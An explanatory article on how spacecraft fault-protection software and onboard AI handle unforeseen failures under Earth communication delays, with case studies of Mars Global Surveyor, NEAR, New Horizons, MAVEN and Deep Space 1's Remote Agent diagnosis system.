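# How autonomous spacecraft and onboard AI handle emergencies nobody foresaw

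## Why a distant spacecraft must act before Earth can answer

Spacecraft autonomy is the ability of a spacecraft to do part of its work without instructions from Earth. Much of that work is routine, such as turning an antenna or keeping a fuel line warm. Some of it involves anomalies, which are any spacecraft behaviour its operators don't expect. The operators, known as Mission Control, are the teams on Earth that monitor and command a spacecraft, whether or not it carries a crew. They or the designers have prepared responses to many anomalies. An unforeseen failure is a failure, or a combination of failures, for which nobody prepared a response in advance.

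Space agencies and companies have tried several kinds of onboard software for handling failures. The oldest kind is a set of fixed safety rules, which spacecraft still carry. Other programs reason from a description of how the spacecraft's parts behave, or steer a landing using radar and cameras. More recently, engineers have turned to neural networks, which learn from examples, and to language models, the technology behind chatbots. All of this software has to work with an unavoidable delay in communication with Earth, because radio signals can't travel faster than light.

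### How long an answer takes

A signal's one-way delay is the distance it travels divided by the speed of light, about 299,792 kilometres per second. At its farthest, Mars is about 401 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal takes about 1,338 seconds, or a little over 22 minutes, to travel between them. The round-trip light time, which is the time for a signal to reach the spacecraft and a reply to return, is twice that.

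| Destination | Distance from Earth | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,400 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars, nearest | 55 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars, farthest | 401 million km | 22 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Saturn, nearest | 1.2 billion km | 67 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Saturn, farthest | 1.66 billion km | 92 minutes | 3 hours 5 minutes |

The delay also means that Mission Control always works from old data. The readings on its screens are as old as the signal's travel time, and a command based on them takes about as long to reach the spacecraft. Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*, an analysis from October 2026, points out that a command that was correct when Earth sent it can be wrong by the time it arrives, because the spacecraft has meanwhile moved, spent fuel or changed its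 configuration.

Sometimes a spacecraft has no link to Earth at all. On 6 April 2026, the Moon blocked all contact with Artemis II, NASA's four-astronaut flight around it, for about 40 minutes, according to The Indian Express' *Artemis II blackout* (2026). Four days later, the capsule lost contact again as it re-entered the atmosphere, because hot, electrically charged gas around it interfered with the radio.

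The longest regular gap in contact is solar conjunction, when the Sun stands between Earth and another planet. For Mars this happens every two years. Gas from the Sun's outer atmosphere could then corrupt a command and make a spacecraft do something unintended, so NASA prefers not to send any. *NASA’s Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* (2023), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes a two-week pause in commands in November 2023. Health reports still came back for most of that time, but for two days Mars was fully behind the Sun's disc and NASA expected to hear nothing. The most recent pause ran from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026, according to the dates in Mars Daily's *NASA team presses MAVEN recovery before Mars solar conjunction*.

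### When Earth can still help

Whether Mission Control can respond to a failure depends on a comparison of times. Let $T_{\text{loss}}$ be the time from the start of the failure until the damage becomes irreversible, $d$ the distance, $c$ the speed of light, and $T_{\text{people}}$ the time people need to notice the problem, work out what it is and agree on a command. The spacecraft has to act by itself if

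$$T_{\text{loss}} < \frac{2d}{c} + T_{\text{people}}$$

During a blackout, the wait until contact returns goes on the right-hand side as well.

A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere to the ground. A signal's round trip between Earth and Mars takes six minutes when the planets are closest. When they are farthest apart, the lander has already been on the surface, intact or not, for a quarter of an hour when the first signal from its entry reaches Earth. Controllers could not guide the landing however quickly they decided, because the round trip takes nearly as long as the landing or longer.

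Whether Earth can respond in time to a pressure fault depends on how fast the pressure changes. If a tank loses one per cent of its gas a day, people have weeks to respond. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, describes a faster fault that could have occurred on Cassini, the probe that orbited Saturn. If a valve failed to close after a routine pressure increase, the tanks could reach a catastrophic pressure before the first measurement of it reached Earth.

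In *'Cabin leak suspected'*, Dobrijevic (2026) reports that the Artemis II astronaut Victor Glover recalled a warning of a suspected cabin leak 15 minutes before the engine burn that sent the crew towards the Moon. He said the warning could have changed everything had it come five minutes later. Controllers on the ground checked the data and found that the cabin pressure was normal, and the burn went ahead (Michigan Public, 2026). The capsule was still orbiting Earth, so signals took almost no time to travel and people could use nearly all of the 15 minutes. If the same warning had come from near Mars, the signal delay would have left controllers nine minutes with the planet at its closest, and with Mars at its farthest their reply would have arrived half an hour after the burn was due.

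Designers can also delay the loss. For example, NASA planned for the Artemis II capsule to respond to a cabin breach during the blackout behind the Moon by feeding oxygen into the cabin to hold the pressure up while the crew got into their suits.

When a camera fails on the way to a planet, Mission Control can usually take its time, because waiting doesn't make the fault worse. During a flyby, a delay can mean losing an observation for good. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues describe an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton in which the camera resets halfway through mapping Triton. A radio signal takes about eight hours to travel to Neptune and back, so the onboard software responds without waiting for Earth. It detects the interruption, checks that the camera works again and rearranges the remaining pictures to cover as much of Triton as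 it still can.

In practice, engineers automate some responses even when a signal could travel to Earth and back well before the deadline. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a statement of the laboratory's design practice, calls for an automatic onboard response only if a response from Mission Control is not feasible or practical, or if action is needed within two weeks of detecting the failure. Two weeks is more than a hundred times the round-trip signal time to Saturn. Mission Control needs the extra time because missions share the large antennas that communicate with deep space and get limited hours on them, so a fault may go unnoticed for some time. Engineers must then diagnose it by comparing hundreds of streams of data with old records and design documents. For most faults, these delays are longer than the signal's travel time.

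### Fault protection

Until Earth can answer, a distant spacecraft relies on fault protection, onboard software that works in a fixed order to detect listed faults and run the response prepared for each.

A monitor reads a measurement, such as a voltage, at regular intervals and compares it with a threshold. Because a cosmic ray or a passing disturbance can corrupt a single reading, the monitor normally triggers a response only after a preset number of bad readings in a row. Engineers call this a persistence filter. If a sensor reports once a second and the filter is set to five, a single false reading triggers nothing, but a real fault runs for five seconds before the spacecraft responds. A longer filter reduces false alarms but delays responses, and designers have to choose its length before they know which of the two will matter.

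The response is a stored list of commands. Morgan describes one for Cassini, which drew its power from three generators that turned heat from decaying plutonium into electricity. Suppose one shorts out. Once the power system detects that the voltage has stayed below its threshold for the length of the filter, it isolates all three generators, switches off everything inessential, brings the voltage back under control and turns the essential equipment on again. The main computer then checks each generator, reconnects the two good ones and puts the spacecraft into a safe state. The spacecraft does all this without help from Earth because its computers would lose their memory if the power stayed down while it waited for instructions.

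When a fault has several possible remedies, JPL's practice is to try them in order of increasing severity. If a false alarm would set off a drastic response, such as an irreversible hardware switch, the practice is to require two independent detections at the same time. The onboard rules only contain the damage, and Mission Control diagnoses the cause in every case.

### Safe mode and the command-loss timer

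Many responses end in safe mode, a minimal state in which a spacecraft keeps itself powered, warm and reachable while it waits for instructions. It stops its current command sequence, switches off its instruments and other nonessential equipment, turns so that nothing overheats or freezes, and switches to a low-gain antenna, which needs less exact pointing. JPL asks that a spacecraft be able to stay in safe mode for at least two weeks. Designers usually keep a last-resort version of the safe-mode software in permanent memory, where a runaway program cannot overwrite it. On Magellan, a probe to Venus, this version took up one kilobyte, according to NASA's *Chapter 11*, a primer on onboard systems.

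All this assumes that Earth can still get a command through. A spacecraft whose receiver has died cannot report the fact, so it carries a command-loss timer. Every command from Earth resets the timer to a set value, a week in NASA's example. If the timer reaches zero, the software assumes that something in the receiving equipment has broken. Cassini would then enter safe mode and wait 15 hours for a command. If none came, the software would start swapping radio units for their spares, pausing five to seven hours after each group of changes so that Mission Control could try the new arrangement. After the last group, it would switch to the backup main computer and start over. Most fault responses stop after a limited number of attempts to avoid reacting endlessly to a false alarm, but this one repeats until a command arrives.

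The timer measures only how long the spacecraft has received nothing from Earth. A broken antenna on Earth produces the same reading as a broken receiver in space or a solar conjunction. A timer set to one week would run out during a two-week conjunction pause unless operators had lengthened it beforehand.

Safe mode is a sound default during cruise. A spacecraft coasting between planets stays on its path even when its computer is idle, so it loses little beyond some observations while people on Earth think about what to do. Safe mode also helps with problems whose causes nobody listed, because its rules respond to effects. A heater that turns on when a tank gets cold will protect the tank whatever made it cold.

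A spacecraft can wait for help from Earth only if it can reach a state in which it has enough power and can communicate. MAVEN, a NASA orbiter that had studied the Martian atmosphere since 2014, passed behind Mars on 6 December 2025 with all its systems working normally, and Mission Control never regained contact. NASA later found a fragment of data in radio recordings showing that the orbiter had emerged in safe mode and spinning. According to CBS News' *NASA declares end of mission for long-lasting Mars orbiter* (2026), it was turning 2.7 times a minute, too fast for its solar panels to collect enough power or for normal communication. Shah (2026), in *NASA Ends MAVEN Mars Mission After Six Months of Silence*, writes that the batteries drained over several hours. Mars was then on the far side of the Sun and a round-trip signal took about 40 minutes, so the delay alone would not have prevented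 Earth from answering in time. But Mission Control had no usable signal to help it diagnose the problem, and the commands it sent blind had no effect. NASA was still looking for the root cause when it ended the mission in June 2026.

Safe mode cannot be the default response during a landing or a decisive engine burn. A capsule cannot pause mid-descent. A probe arriving at a planet must fire its engine at the right moment to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. If it shuts down to wait for advice, it flies past undamaged but cannot try again. JPL therefore reverses the usual priorities for what it calls critical events, such as orbit insertion. The fault response must make sure the event is completed on time, and the spacecraft's safety comes second until it is over. Operators may switch off certain monitors during the event so that a false alarm cannot stop the engine.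 In a milder example from Castano and colleagues' Neptune study, power use rises unexpectedly during an engine burn, and the software keeps the engine running and postpones a camera observation.

During these few minutes, the spacecraft has to keep working despite whatever is wrong with it. This makes the designers' job much harder, because they must decide in advance how it should carry on after each fault.

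### Foreseen faults, combinations and gaps in the model

A foreseen fault is one that engineers listed in advance, such as Cassini's shorted generator. The planned response may still fail, but somebody has thought about it and probably tested it.

In an unforeseen combination, each fault is on the list, but nobody considered them together. There are too many combinations to list them all. Two hundred separate faults make 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three, even ignoring the order in which they occur. At minimum, JPL therefore requires the software to assume that faults occur one at a time, and that the next one arrives no sooner than the response to the first has finished. Handling several independent faults at once is a goal rather than a requirement. According to Morgan, the design treats further alarms during a response as symptoms of the original fault. This keeps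 the software's behaviour predictable and is usually correct, but if a second, real fault occurs during the response, the software misclassifies it as a symptom of the first. In the best-known case of losses arriving together, the crew of Apollo 13 lost their oxygen supply in 1970, and with it most of their electric power.

Other situations fall outside the designers' model, meaning their whole set of assumptions about the parts, the surroundings and the people sending commands. In these cases, their list of expected faults rests on a false assumption. JPL's stated practice is that fault protection usually need not cover operator mistakes or errors in the design of the spacecraft or its software, to keep its development simple. Rules that react to effects still give some protection. But they can also do harm, because a response that is safe under the designers' assumptions may be dangerous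 when those assumptions are wrong. In 2006, for example, Mars Global Surveyor went into safe mode in an orientation that exposed a battery to the Sun.

Learned systems have a similar limit, set by their training data. Engineers give a neural network examples instead of a list of cases, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs on those examples are right on average. The training distribution is the range of inputs from which the examples come, together with how often each kind occurs. An input is outside the training distribution if the training data contained few or no examples of its kind. For instance, if a network learned to recognise craters from pictures taken under a high Sun, pictures of the same craters in long shadows are outside its training distribution.

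The reason this matters is in the arithmetic of training. The procedure makes the average error small,

$$\sum_x P(x)\, \text{error}(x)$$

where $P(x)$ is how often input $x$ turns up. If $P(x)$ is close to zero, even a huge error on $x$ barely moves the sum, so training puts almost no pressure on what the network does there. The output may happen to be sensible. Nothing in the procedure makes it so.

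A fixed rule behaves much the same way in a case its author never considered. For example, a rule that opens a vent when a pressure reading stays too high depends on a working sensor. If the sensor sticks at a high value, the rule vents a healthy tank, and the command looks exactly like a correct one. Both the network and the rule produce an answer even when the conditions that justified it no longer hold, and neither includes a warning unless somebody has added a separate check.

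Engineers can find the limits of a pre-programmed rule beforehand more easily than those of a neural network. They can read the rule, ask what it assumes and work out what it will do with a stuck sensor. A network's assumptions lie in a large collection of examples, and it is hard to know what the network will do beyond them without trying it. Wang (2025) makes the usual case for putting AI on board in *Space AI*, a survey of the field, arguing that communication delays, uncertain surroundings and urgent decisions make rigid pre-programmed behaviour inadequate for many coming missions. That seems right about the rules. A learned replacement may well cope with more variety than any list of rules, but what it can handle depends on what its examples contained, and examples of a failure that has never happened can only come from someone who imagined it or from a simulator that someone built.

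## Mars Global Surveyor, 2006: a safety response that destroyed the spacecraft

Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA orbiter launched in 1996 to map Mars, worked for ten years, longer than any earlier spacecraft sent to the planet. NASA lost contact with it on 2 November 2006. *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of a NASA internal review board, traces the loss to an operator error five months earlier and to a chain of automatic responses. The software followed its rules as written, and the batteries were empty within half a day.

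### The faulty upload

The failure began with routine maintenance. The orbiter carried two redundant control systems whose settings operators were supposed to keep identical. One setting was the angle at which the main dish antenna should point if the spacecraft entered contingency mode, its version of safe mode. In September 2005, operators updated this angle on the two systems at different times and with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to affect the pointing, but a later readout of the whole memory showed the mismatch, and in June 2006 the team sent a correction.

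The correction went to the wrong memory addresses and overwrote two settings with wrong values. One setting limited how far a solar array could turn. The other was the antenna angle for contingency mode, which the correction was meant to fix.

The mistake had no effect for five months because the spacecraft used the antenna angle only in contingency mode, and the array limit mattered only when a command would have moved the array too far. The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the mistake. NASA had cut the mission's budget and staff as it extended the mission. The board found no direct evidence that these cuts caused the loss, though it judged that they can raise the risk.

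### How the rules responded

On 2 November, controllers sent commands to turn the solar arrays away from the Sun to control the temperature. With its limit disabled, one array kept turning until it hit its hard stop, the physical end of its travel. The software could detect that the array was not moving as commanded, but it had no reading to distinguish a jammed joint from a healthy one pushed against its stop, and its rule was to treat the joint as stuck.

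That rule was reasonable for a spacecraft with moving parts that nobody could inspect or repair. The first remedies were also mild. SpaceRef's *NASA Loses Contact With Mars Global Surveyor* (2006) describes how the software switched to a backup motor controller and then to a backup circuit connection, which would have cured a jam caused by failed electronics. When a scheduled 13-minute radio contact began, the spacecraft reported numerous alarms, but also that the array was turning freely on the backup hardware. The data showed no sign of immediate danger. The operations team at Lockheed Martin, the company that flew the orbiter for NASA, called in engineers. At the next contact, about two hours later, the main receivers on Earth did not detect the normal signal.

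By then the spacecraft had gone into contingency mode. An array that is really stuck may point away from the Sun and leave the spacecraft short of power. The prepared response therefore turned the whole spacecraft until the array faced the Sun, which made communication with Earth less effective but is worthwhile when an array is jammed. According to JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*, however, the response did not check that the new orientation was thermally safe. The turn left one of the two batteries in direct sunlight. According to an early account in Astronomy, *Software bug downed Mars probe* (2007), the radiator meant to cool the battery was pointing at the Sun.

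The next rule to fire was meant to protect the batteries from overcharging. A full battery turns further charging current into heat, so a rising temperature is a useful sign that charging should stop. The power software detected a hot battery, treated it as overcharged and cut off the current, then did the same on every orbit that followed. Because the heat came from the Sun, stopping the current did nothing to cool the battery and prevented it from recharging.

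The second battery kept charging but could not support the electrical load that the two normally shared. The board estimated that the spacecraft lost all its functions within five or six orbits. That is 9.8 to 11.8 hours at the 117.65 minutes per orbit given in Malin Space Science Systems' *Mission Background*.

### Why Earth could not intervene

The signal delay left time for a rescue, since even with Mars at its farthest, a signal could have made the round trip 13 times in ten hours. But the second corrupted setting pointed the antenna away from Earth when the spacecraft was in the right orientation to communicate, so controllers never received the temperature and power readings that would have revealed the problem. They sent commands several times without success. A command-loss timer set to a week, as in NASA's example, would have been little help because the batteries were empty long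 before that.

Radio-science equipment on Earth, running a pre-programmed observation, had recorded a faint signal from the orbiter a few hours after the first alarms. The signal was too weak for the main receivers, and engineers didn't discover the recording until the following week. SpaceRef's account, from the week of the loss, has a signal without data arriving on 5 November, which doesn't quite fit the board's later estimate that the power had run out long before then. Two other Mars orbiters began searching for the spacecraft on 14 November but also failed to find it, and NASA ended the recovery effort in January 2007.

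The board recommended reviewing non-routine changes to stored data more closely before upload, and checking other spacecraft's contingency modes for the risk of overheating. Closer review might have stopped the error in June. Checking Mars Global Surveyor's own contingency mode might have saved the orbiter even with the error in its memory, because a response that kept the battery out of the Sun would have left more time to restore contact.

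### NEAR's aborted engine burn, 1998

Eight years earlier, another spacecraft had survived a safety response that went wrong. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built and operated NEAR, the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous probe. On 20 December 1998, NEAR was 238,000 kilometres from the asteroid Eros and due to fire its main engine for 15 minutes, the first of four burns that would bring it into orbit. The engine shut down within a fraction of a second. A signal took almost 21 minutes to reach Earth, so the onboard software had to respond on its own.

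*The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) gives the review board's findings. A rule stopped any burn in which the spacecraft accelerated sideways by more than 0.10 metres per second squared, because this could mean the engine was pushing it off course. When the engine lit, the accelerometers measured a jolt that probably exceeded 0.15. The jolt was normal for this engine, but the rule averaged only four readings over four hundredths of a second, which was too short a time for the jolt to pass. The engine had produced a similar jolt in July 1997, the only other time it had fired in flight, but the team had not recognised its significance.

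Stopping the burn was safe in itself. The spacecraft would have missed its planned rendezvous with Eros, but a backup burn was ready for the next day. The trouble came from a missing line in the stored abort commands. NEAR normally made small turns with reaction wheels, which are motor-driven wheels that rotate the spacecraft one way as they spin up the other way. During the burn it used more forceful thrusters, and the missing line should have switched control back to the wheels after an abort. The version for the 1997 burn had included that line, and the board could not find out when or why somebody had changed the commands.

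NEAR started its turn to the safe orientation with its large thrusters. The abort commands cut power to those thrusters 24 seconds after the shutdown, as planned, but the spacecraft was turning too fast for its reaction wheels to stop it, and it rotated past the point where it faced the Sun. It lost contact with Earth 37 seconds after the shutdown and did not regain it for 27 hours.

Several rules then interfered with one another. The software detected too much rotation and prepared a momentum dump, in which thrusters fire to remove rotation from the spacecraft and its wheels. During a dump, NEAR temporarily stopped steering towards the Sun. When the first dump ended, the thrusters stayed powered for a few seconds, and the control software was still set to steer with them. It fired them to turn NEAR back towards the Sun, which added rotation again and set off a second dump.

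Another rule limited how long the thrusters could run. If a dump lasted more than 300 seconds, the spacecraft treated this as a fault in the computer handling the sensors and thrusters and switched to its twin. The control software normally ended a dump after 270 seconds, but starting one used up most of the 30-second margin. The second dump exceeded the limit and triggered the switch. The switch happened to return steering to the wheels, which corrected the missing command. In the board's simulations, the spacecraft recovered soon afterwards unless the engineers added a further fault.

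In flight it didn't recover. The rule switched back and forth between the two computers until it reached its limit of five switches. After that, nothing limited the length of a dump, and one lasted more than 1,000 seconds. By the end, NEAR had carried out 15 dumps, fired its thrusters thousands of times and used 29 of its 165 kilograms of fuel. The board ran 128 simulations and found 17 software errors, but could not explain why the dumps went on for so long. The detailed records that might have explained this were lost because another rule had switched off the data recorder to save power when the voltage fell.

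### Why NEAR survived

The same low-voltage rule helped keep the spacecraft alive. It reduced the demand on the battery, which the solar panels recharged in the quiet periods between groups of dumps, when they pointed roughly at the Sun. NEAR was also travelling around the Sun, far from any planet, so it did not pass through a shadow every two hours as an orbiter can. In its lowest safe mode, it only had to face its panels to the Sun and rotate around that line once every three hours. When controllers found the signal, the battery was full and the spacecraft was stable. On its second rotation, they commanded it to stop turning.

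Hoffman and colleagues credit the fault protection with keeping the battery from discharging completely, but they write that it may have prolonged the recovery. Nobody knows why the dumps stopped, so it's hard to say how much of the survival was due to good design.

The mission also had some slack. On 3 January 1999 NEAR fired its engine for 24 minutes to catch up with Eros, which had overtaken it. *NEAR Mission Design*, by Dunham, McAdams and Farquhar, records that in February 2000, 13 months later than planned, NEAR became the first spacecraft to orbit an asteroid. The spacecraft had enough fuel left for the original mission, with little or no margin. The board warned that NEAR could not survive another such event.

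On both NEAR and Mars Global Surveyor, the error was in something the spacecraft used only in an emergency, so years of normal flight could not expose it. The NEAR team had simulated the burn beforehand, but only assuming it would succeed. When engineers later simulated an abort with the same commands, every run went wrong.

### New Horizons, 2015

NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its only flyby of Pluto. Its main computer was overloaded because it was compressing old data to free up memory while also storing the commands for the flyby. NASA found no hardware or software fault and attributed the problem to a timing flaw in the command sequence, so the trouble had started with instructions from Earth, as it had with the other two spacecraft.

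The onboard software switched to the backup computer, entered safe mode and began transmitting again. Engineers lost contact at 1:54 p.m. Eastern Daylight Time and regained it at 3:15 p.m. (Sky & Telescope, 2015). They could tell from the new data what had happened. They had the spacecraft out of safe mode the next day, although a message and its reply took about nine hours (The Planetary Society, *New Horizons enters safe mode 10 days before Pluto flyby*).

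Several things made this possible. The response removed the cause, because the backup computer was not doing both jobs. The spacecraft drew its power from a plutonium generator, so it did not need to face the Sun. It was coasting, so it stayed on course for Pluto, and it could still communicate with Earth. But time was short, because the flyby commands had to start on 7 July, which left room for about seven exchanges of messages.

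*New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) reports that the mission gave up 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach. According to SpaceNews, Alan Stern, the mission's lead scientist, told reporters that the loss was far below one per cent if observations were weighted by scientific value.

A three-day interruption during the flyby would have ruined most of the mission. For the nine days of the flyby, the designers had replaced safe mode with "encounter mode". If the computer failed, it would restart, signal Earth for help and meanwhile return to its list of observations. Restarting and returning to the list took about seven minutes. The team scheduled the most important observations twice, at least seven minutes apart, so that a single restart could not spoil both. They had rehearsed the full nine days in 2013.

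### What NASA has established about MAVEN

Much less is known about what happened to MAVEN, an orbiter that came out from behind Mars on 6 December 2025 in safe mode and spinning too fast to keep its batteries charged. Scientific American (2026) reports that the spacecraft last sent detailed information on 4 December, followed by a small amount of tracking data two days later. NASA interprets the spin as a sign that MAVEN's orbit was disrupted. The Curiosity rover looked for MAVEN from the surface on two days in mid-December and did not find it.

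These findings don't show what started the spin or whether it began before or after the switch to safe mode, so nobody can yet say whether the safety response helped, did harm or made no difference. Exame's *Nasa depende de sondas de até 25 anos para explorar Marte* (2026) reported on 28 October that the cause was still not public and that NASA expected to release a report before the end of the year. The drained batteries and the faint signal later found in a recording resemble the Mars Global Surveyor case, but they aren't evidence of a common cause.

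### Too many combinations to list

One might hope to prevent such losses by writing a rule for each combination of faults. But even a list of 100 possible faults, half as many as in the earlier example, gives this many pairs and groups of three:

$$\binom{100}{2} = \frac{100 \times 99}{2} = 4{,}950 \qquad \binom{100}{3} = \frac{100 \times 99 \times 98}{6} = 161{,}700$$

The NEAR board's 128 simulations took seven months. At that pace, running one simulation for each pair of faults would take more than 22 years, and running one for each group of three would take more than 700. Faster simulators would shorten this considerably. But the order of the faults can also matter, and testing every order would double the number of runs for pairs and multiply the number for groups of three by six. The time between faults can matter too. On NEAR, a few seconds of leftover thruster power determined whether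 there was one momentum dump or two.

Even the full count would have missed the Mars Global Surveyor failure unless the 100 faults had included a correction sent to the wrong memory address. Such lists usually leave out operator mistakes.

Fault-protection engineers have a good reply to this argument. They can write rules that respond to effects instead of causes, and there are few effects. A spacecraft needs enough power, a safe temperature, the right pointing and contact with Earth. If each of these four is either fine or in trouble, there are only 15 combinations in which something is wrong. One response to low voltage can cover a shorted wire, a stuck solar array or a fault that nobody has thought of.

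New Horizons supports the reply. The spacecraft only had to detect that its main computer was in trouble and switch to the other one, so it didn't need a rule for data compression coinciding with a memory upload. NEAR's low-voltage rule also worked without any information about a missing command.

The other rules on NEAR and Mars Global Surveyor fit the reply less well. They too were triggered by effects, but their remedies depended on a guess about the cause. Cutting the charging current makes sense if charging has heated the battery, and switching computers makes sense if the computer is keeping the thrusters firing. If the guess is wrong, the rule treats a fault the spacecraft does not have and may do so repeatedly, as when Mars Global Surveyor cut the charging current to its hot battery on every orbit.

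The four effects are also not independent, because a spacecraft's orientation determines how much sunlight its panels receive, which parts heat up and where a fixed antenna points. Mars Global Surveyor turned to protect its power supply, but this overheated a battery and led to a loss of power. NEAR stopped facing the Sun while it slowed its rotation, and its battery ran down. A designer who groups responses by effect still has to check how each response affects the other three groups. With only four groups, this is manageable and takes far less work than testing thousands of pairs. The recommendation to check contingency modes for overheating covers part of this work.

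Contact is the hardest of the four to protect this way, because a spacecraft cannot measure whether Earth is receiving its signal. Mars Global Surveyor had no direct reading to show that its antenna angle was wrong.

With the battery, however, the spacecraft could have tested its guess that overcharging was the problem. An overcharged battery should cool once the current stops. This one sat in sunlight and had started to heat up after the spacecraft turned. If a program had compared the temperature with the charging history and the direction of the Sun, the comparison would have provided grounds to reject overcharging and look for another explanation. Model-based diagnosis, which NASA had already tried in space in 1999, is a method for finding the explanation that fits all the readings.

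## Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, 1999: software that reasoned about its own faults

Remote Agent was a program that planned a spacecraft's activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults. NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL developed it. In May 1999 it controlled parts of Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to test 12 new technologies. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the developers' account, reports that the flight met all its objectives, although a programming error in Remote Agent stopped the first run within a day.

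### How a goal became commands

Operators normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands, but Remote Agent accepted goals. The goals stored for the flight test were to spend an hour each day working out the spacecraft's orbit from pictures of asteroids, and to run the ion engine, which gives weak thrust over long periods, for at most 12 hours.

Remote Agent split its work among three programs. One of them, the planner, turned goals into a schedule by searching for an arrangement of activities that satisfied a set of constraints. For example, the camera could not take pictures while the engine was thrusting. Thrusting required 2,416 watts, a fixed pointing direction throughout, and a period of engine standby immediately before and after. When the goals included asteroid pictures, the planner got the list of asteroids to photograph from the navigation software and added the turns needed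 to point the camera at them. Producing a plan took 50 to 90 minutes on the flight computer.

The executive turned each scheduled activity into individual commands. To take navigation images, it commanded the camera to take a number of pictures and treated "camera on" as a condition to maintain until the last one. If the camera switched off partway, the executive would try to switch it on again.

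The third program, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. It received a copy of every command, along with sensor readings that other software had simplified into categories such as "high", "normal" and "low". It used these to work out the condition of each component. If a command did not have the expected effect, Livingstone looked for the most likely failure that would explain the readings and suggested a repair to the executive.

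The executive tried such repairs while the activity was still under way, using spare time in the plan. If none worked, it discarded the plan, put the spacecraft in standby and had the planner generate a new plan that accounted for the broken part. Under ordinary fault protection, the spacecraft would usually go into safe mode at this point, and people on Earth would write the new plan.

### A rule and a model

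A fixed rule specifies the response to a fault. For example, a rule might tell the software to resend an "on" command if the device still reads "off", and to enter safe mode after three failures. The engineer who wrote the rule has already considered the possible causes and decided what to do about them, but the software contains only the decision.

Livingstone's model listed the spacecraft's components, their connections, and the healthy and failed modes each component could be in. It also described how a component behaves in each mode. A closed valve, for instance, has no flow in or out. A general-purpose search used these descriptions first to find a diagnosis and then to find a repair. Engineers could therefore add a component to the model without writing a rule for every combination of faults involving it.

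This helps when a repair has side effects. On Deep Space 1, a single circuit board communicated with both the motors that pointed the engine and the motors that turned the solar panels. Switching the board off and on could clear a fault in the engine motors, but it also interrupted control of the panels. Someone writing a rule for the engine alone could easily overlook the panels.

The models were coarse on purpose. A switch can stick because too much current has welded its contacts together or because the circuit that drives it has failed. If the symptoms and the repair are the same, the model needs only one mode, "stuck". So Livingstone could respond correctly to a cause nobody had listed, as long as the model included its effect. Safety rules that react to effects have the same advantage.

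### A diagnosis worked by hand

Suppose the executive sends an "on" command to a device's power switch, and the sensor on that switch then reads "off". Either the switch or the sensor could be at fault. The table lists four possible modes for each, with made-up probabilities.

| Component | Mode | Behaviour after the command | Assumed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Working | On | 0.970 |
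| Switch | Missed the command | Off, but a second command will work | 0.020 |
| Switch | Stuck | Off permanently | 0.009 |
| Switch | Unknown | Anything | 0.001 |
| Sensor | Working | Reports the switch correctly | 0.980 |
| Sensor | Stuck at "off" | Always reads "off" | 0.010 |
| Sensor | Stuck at "on" | Always reads "on" | 0.009 |
| Sensor | Unknown | Anything | 0.001 |

Four switch modes and four sensor modes make 16 combinations. The reading rules out five of them: the four in which the sensor is stuck at "on", and the one in which both parts are working. If the two parts fail independently, the prior probability of each remaining combination is the product of its two entries. The 11 products add up to 0.0404, so the probability of a combination given the reading is

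$$P(\text{combination} \mid \text{reading}) = \frac{P(\text{switch mode}) \times P(\text{sensor mode})}{0.0404}$$

| Switch | Sensor | Prior probability | Share after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the command | Working | 0.01960 | 48.5% |
| Working | Stuck at "off" | 0.00970 | 24.0% |
| Stuck | Working | 0.00882 | 21.8% |
| Unknown | Working | 0.00098 | 2.4% |
| Working | Unknown | 0.00097 | 2.4% |
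| Six combinations with both parts faulty | | 0.00033 | 0.8% |

The calculation slightly favours the unknown modes, because it treats any mode that allows the reading as if it were certain to produce it.

The best first step is to send the command again. This takes little effort, fixes the most likely fault and does no harm if the switch is already on. If the sensor still reads "off", the explanation in the first row is ruled out. The probability of a stuck sensor is then 47 per cent and that of a stuck switch 42 per cent, so the ranking gives little basis for choosing between them. If the sensor is stuck, the executive can ignore the reading and carry on, but if the switch is stuck, the planner has to do without the device.

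Measuring the current in the power line would show whether a device was on, because the current rises when a device comes on. Livingstone's model of Deep Space 1 included three current sensors and allowed for failures in those sensors too.

On the real spacecraft, Livingstone could not list every combination of modes. Its model had 12 power switches with seven modes each and 12 switch sensors with four each, which alone have $28^{12}$ combinations, or more than 200 quadrillion. It therefore tried the most likely combinations first and used each contradiction to rule out others. In the example, the reading shows that the switch and the sensor cannot both be working, so the search can skip every combination for the whole spacecraft in which both work.

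### What the label "unknown" can do

Nearly every component in the model had an "unknown" mode for behaviour that fitted none of the others. If the device in the example drew half its normal current, which no other mode allowed, Livingstone could still diagnose an unforeseen failure in some component. A list of rules could not do this if none of its thresholds covered the case.

But the unknown mode is compatible with any reading only because it predicts nothing, so it also offers no repair. A repair requires an action that leads from the failed mode back to a working one, and nobody can specify that action for a failure they have not described. The software can switch to a spare or plan without the part, but it may be unable to tell which part to avoid. In the example, an unknown fault in the switch and an unknown fault in the sensor are almost equally likely.

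The model left out some failures. It had no failed mode for the lines that distribute power, because the developers considered such a failure too unlikely and too catastrophic to include. If a line had failed, the search could have attributed the readings only to faults in the parts connected to it.

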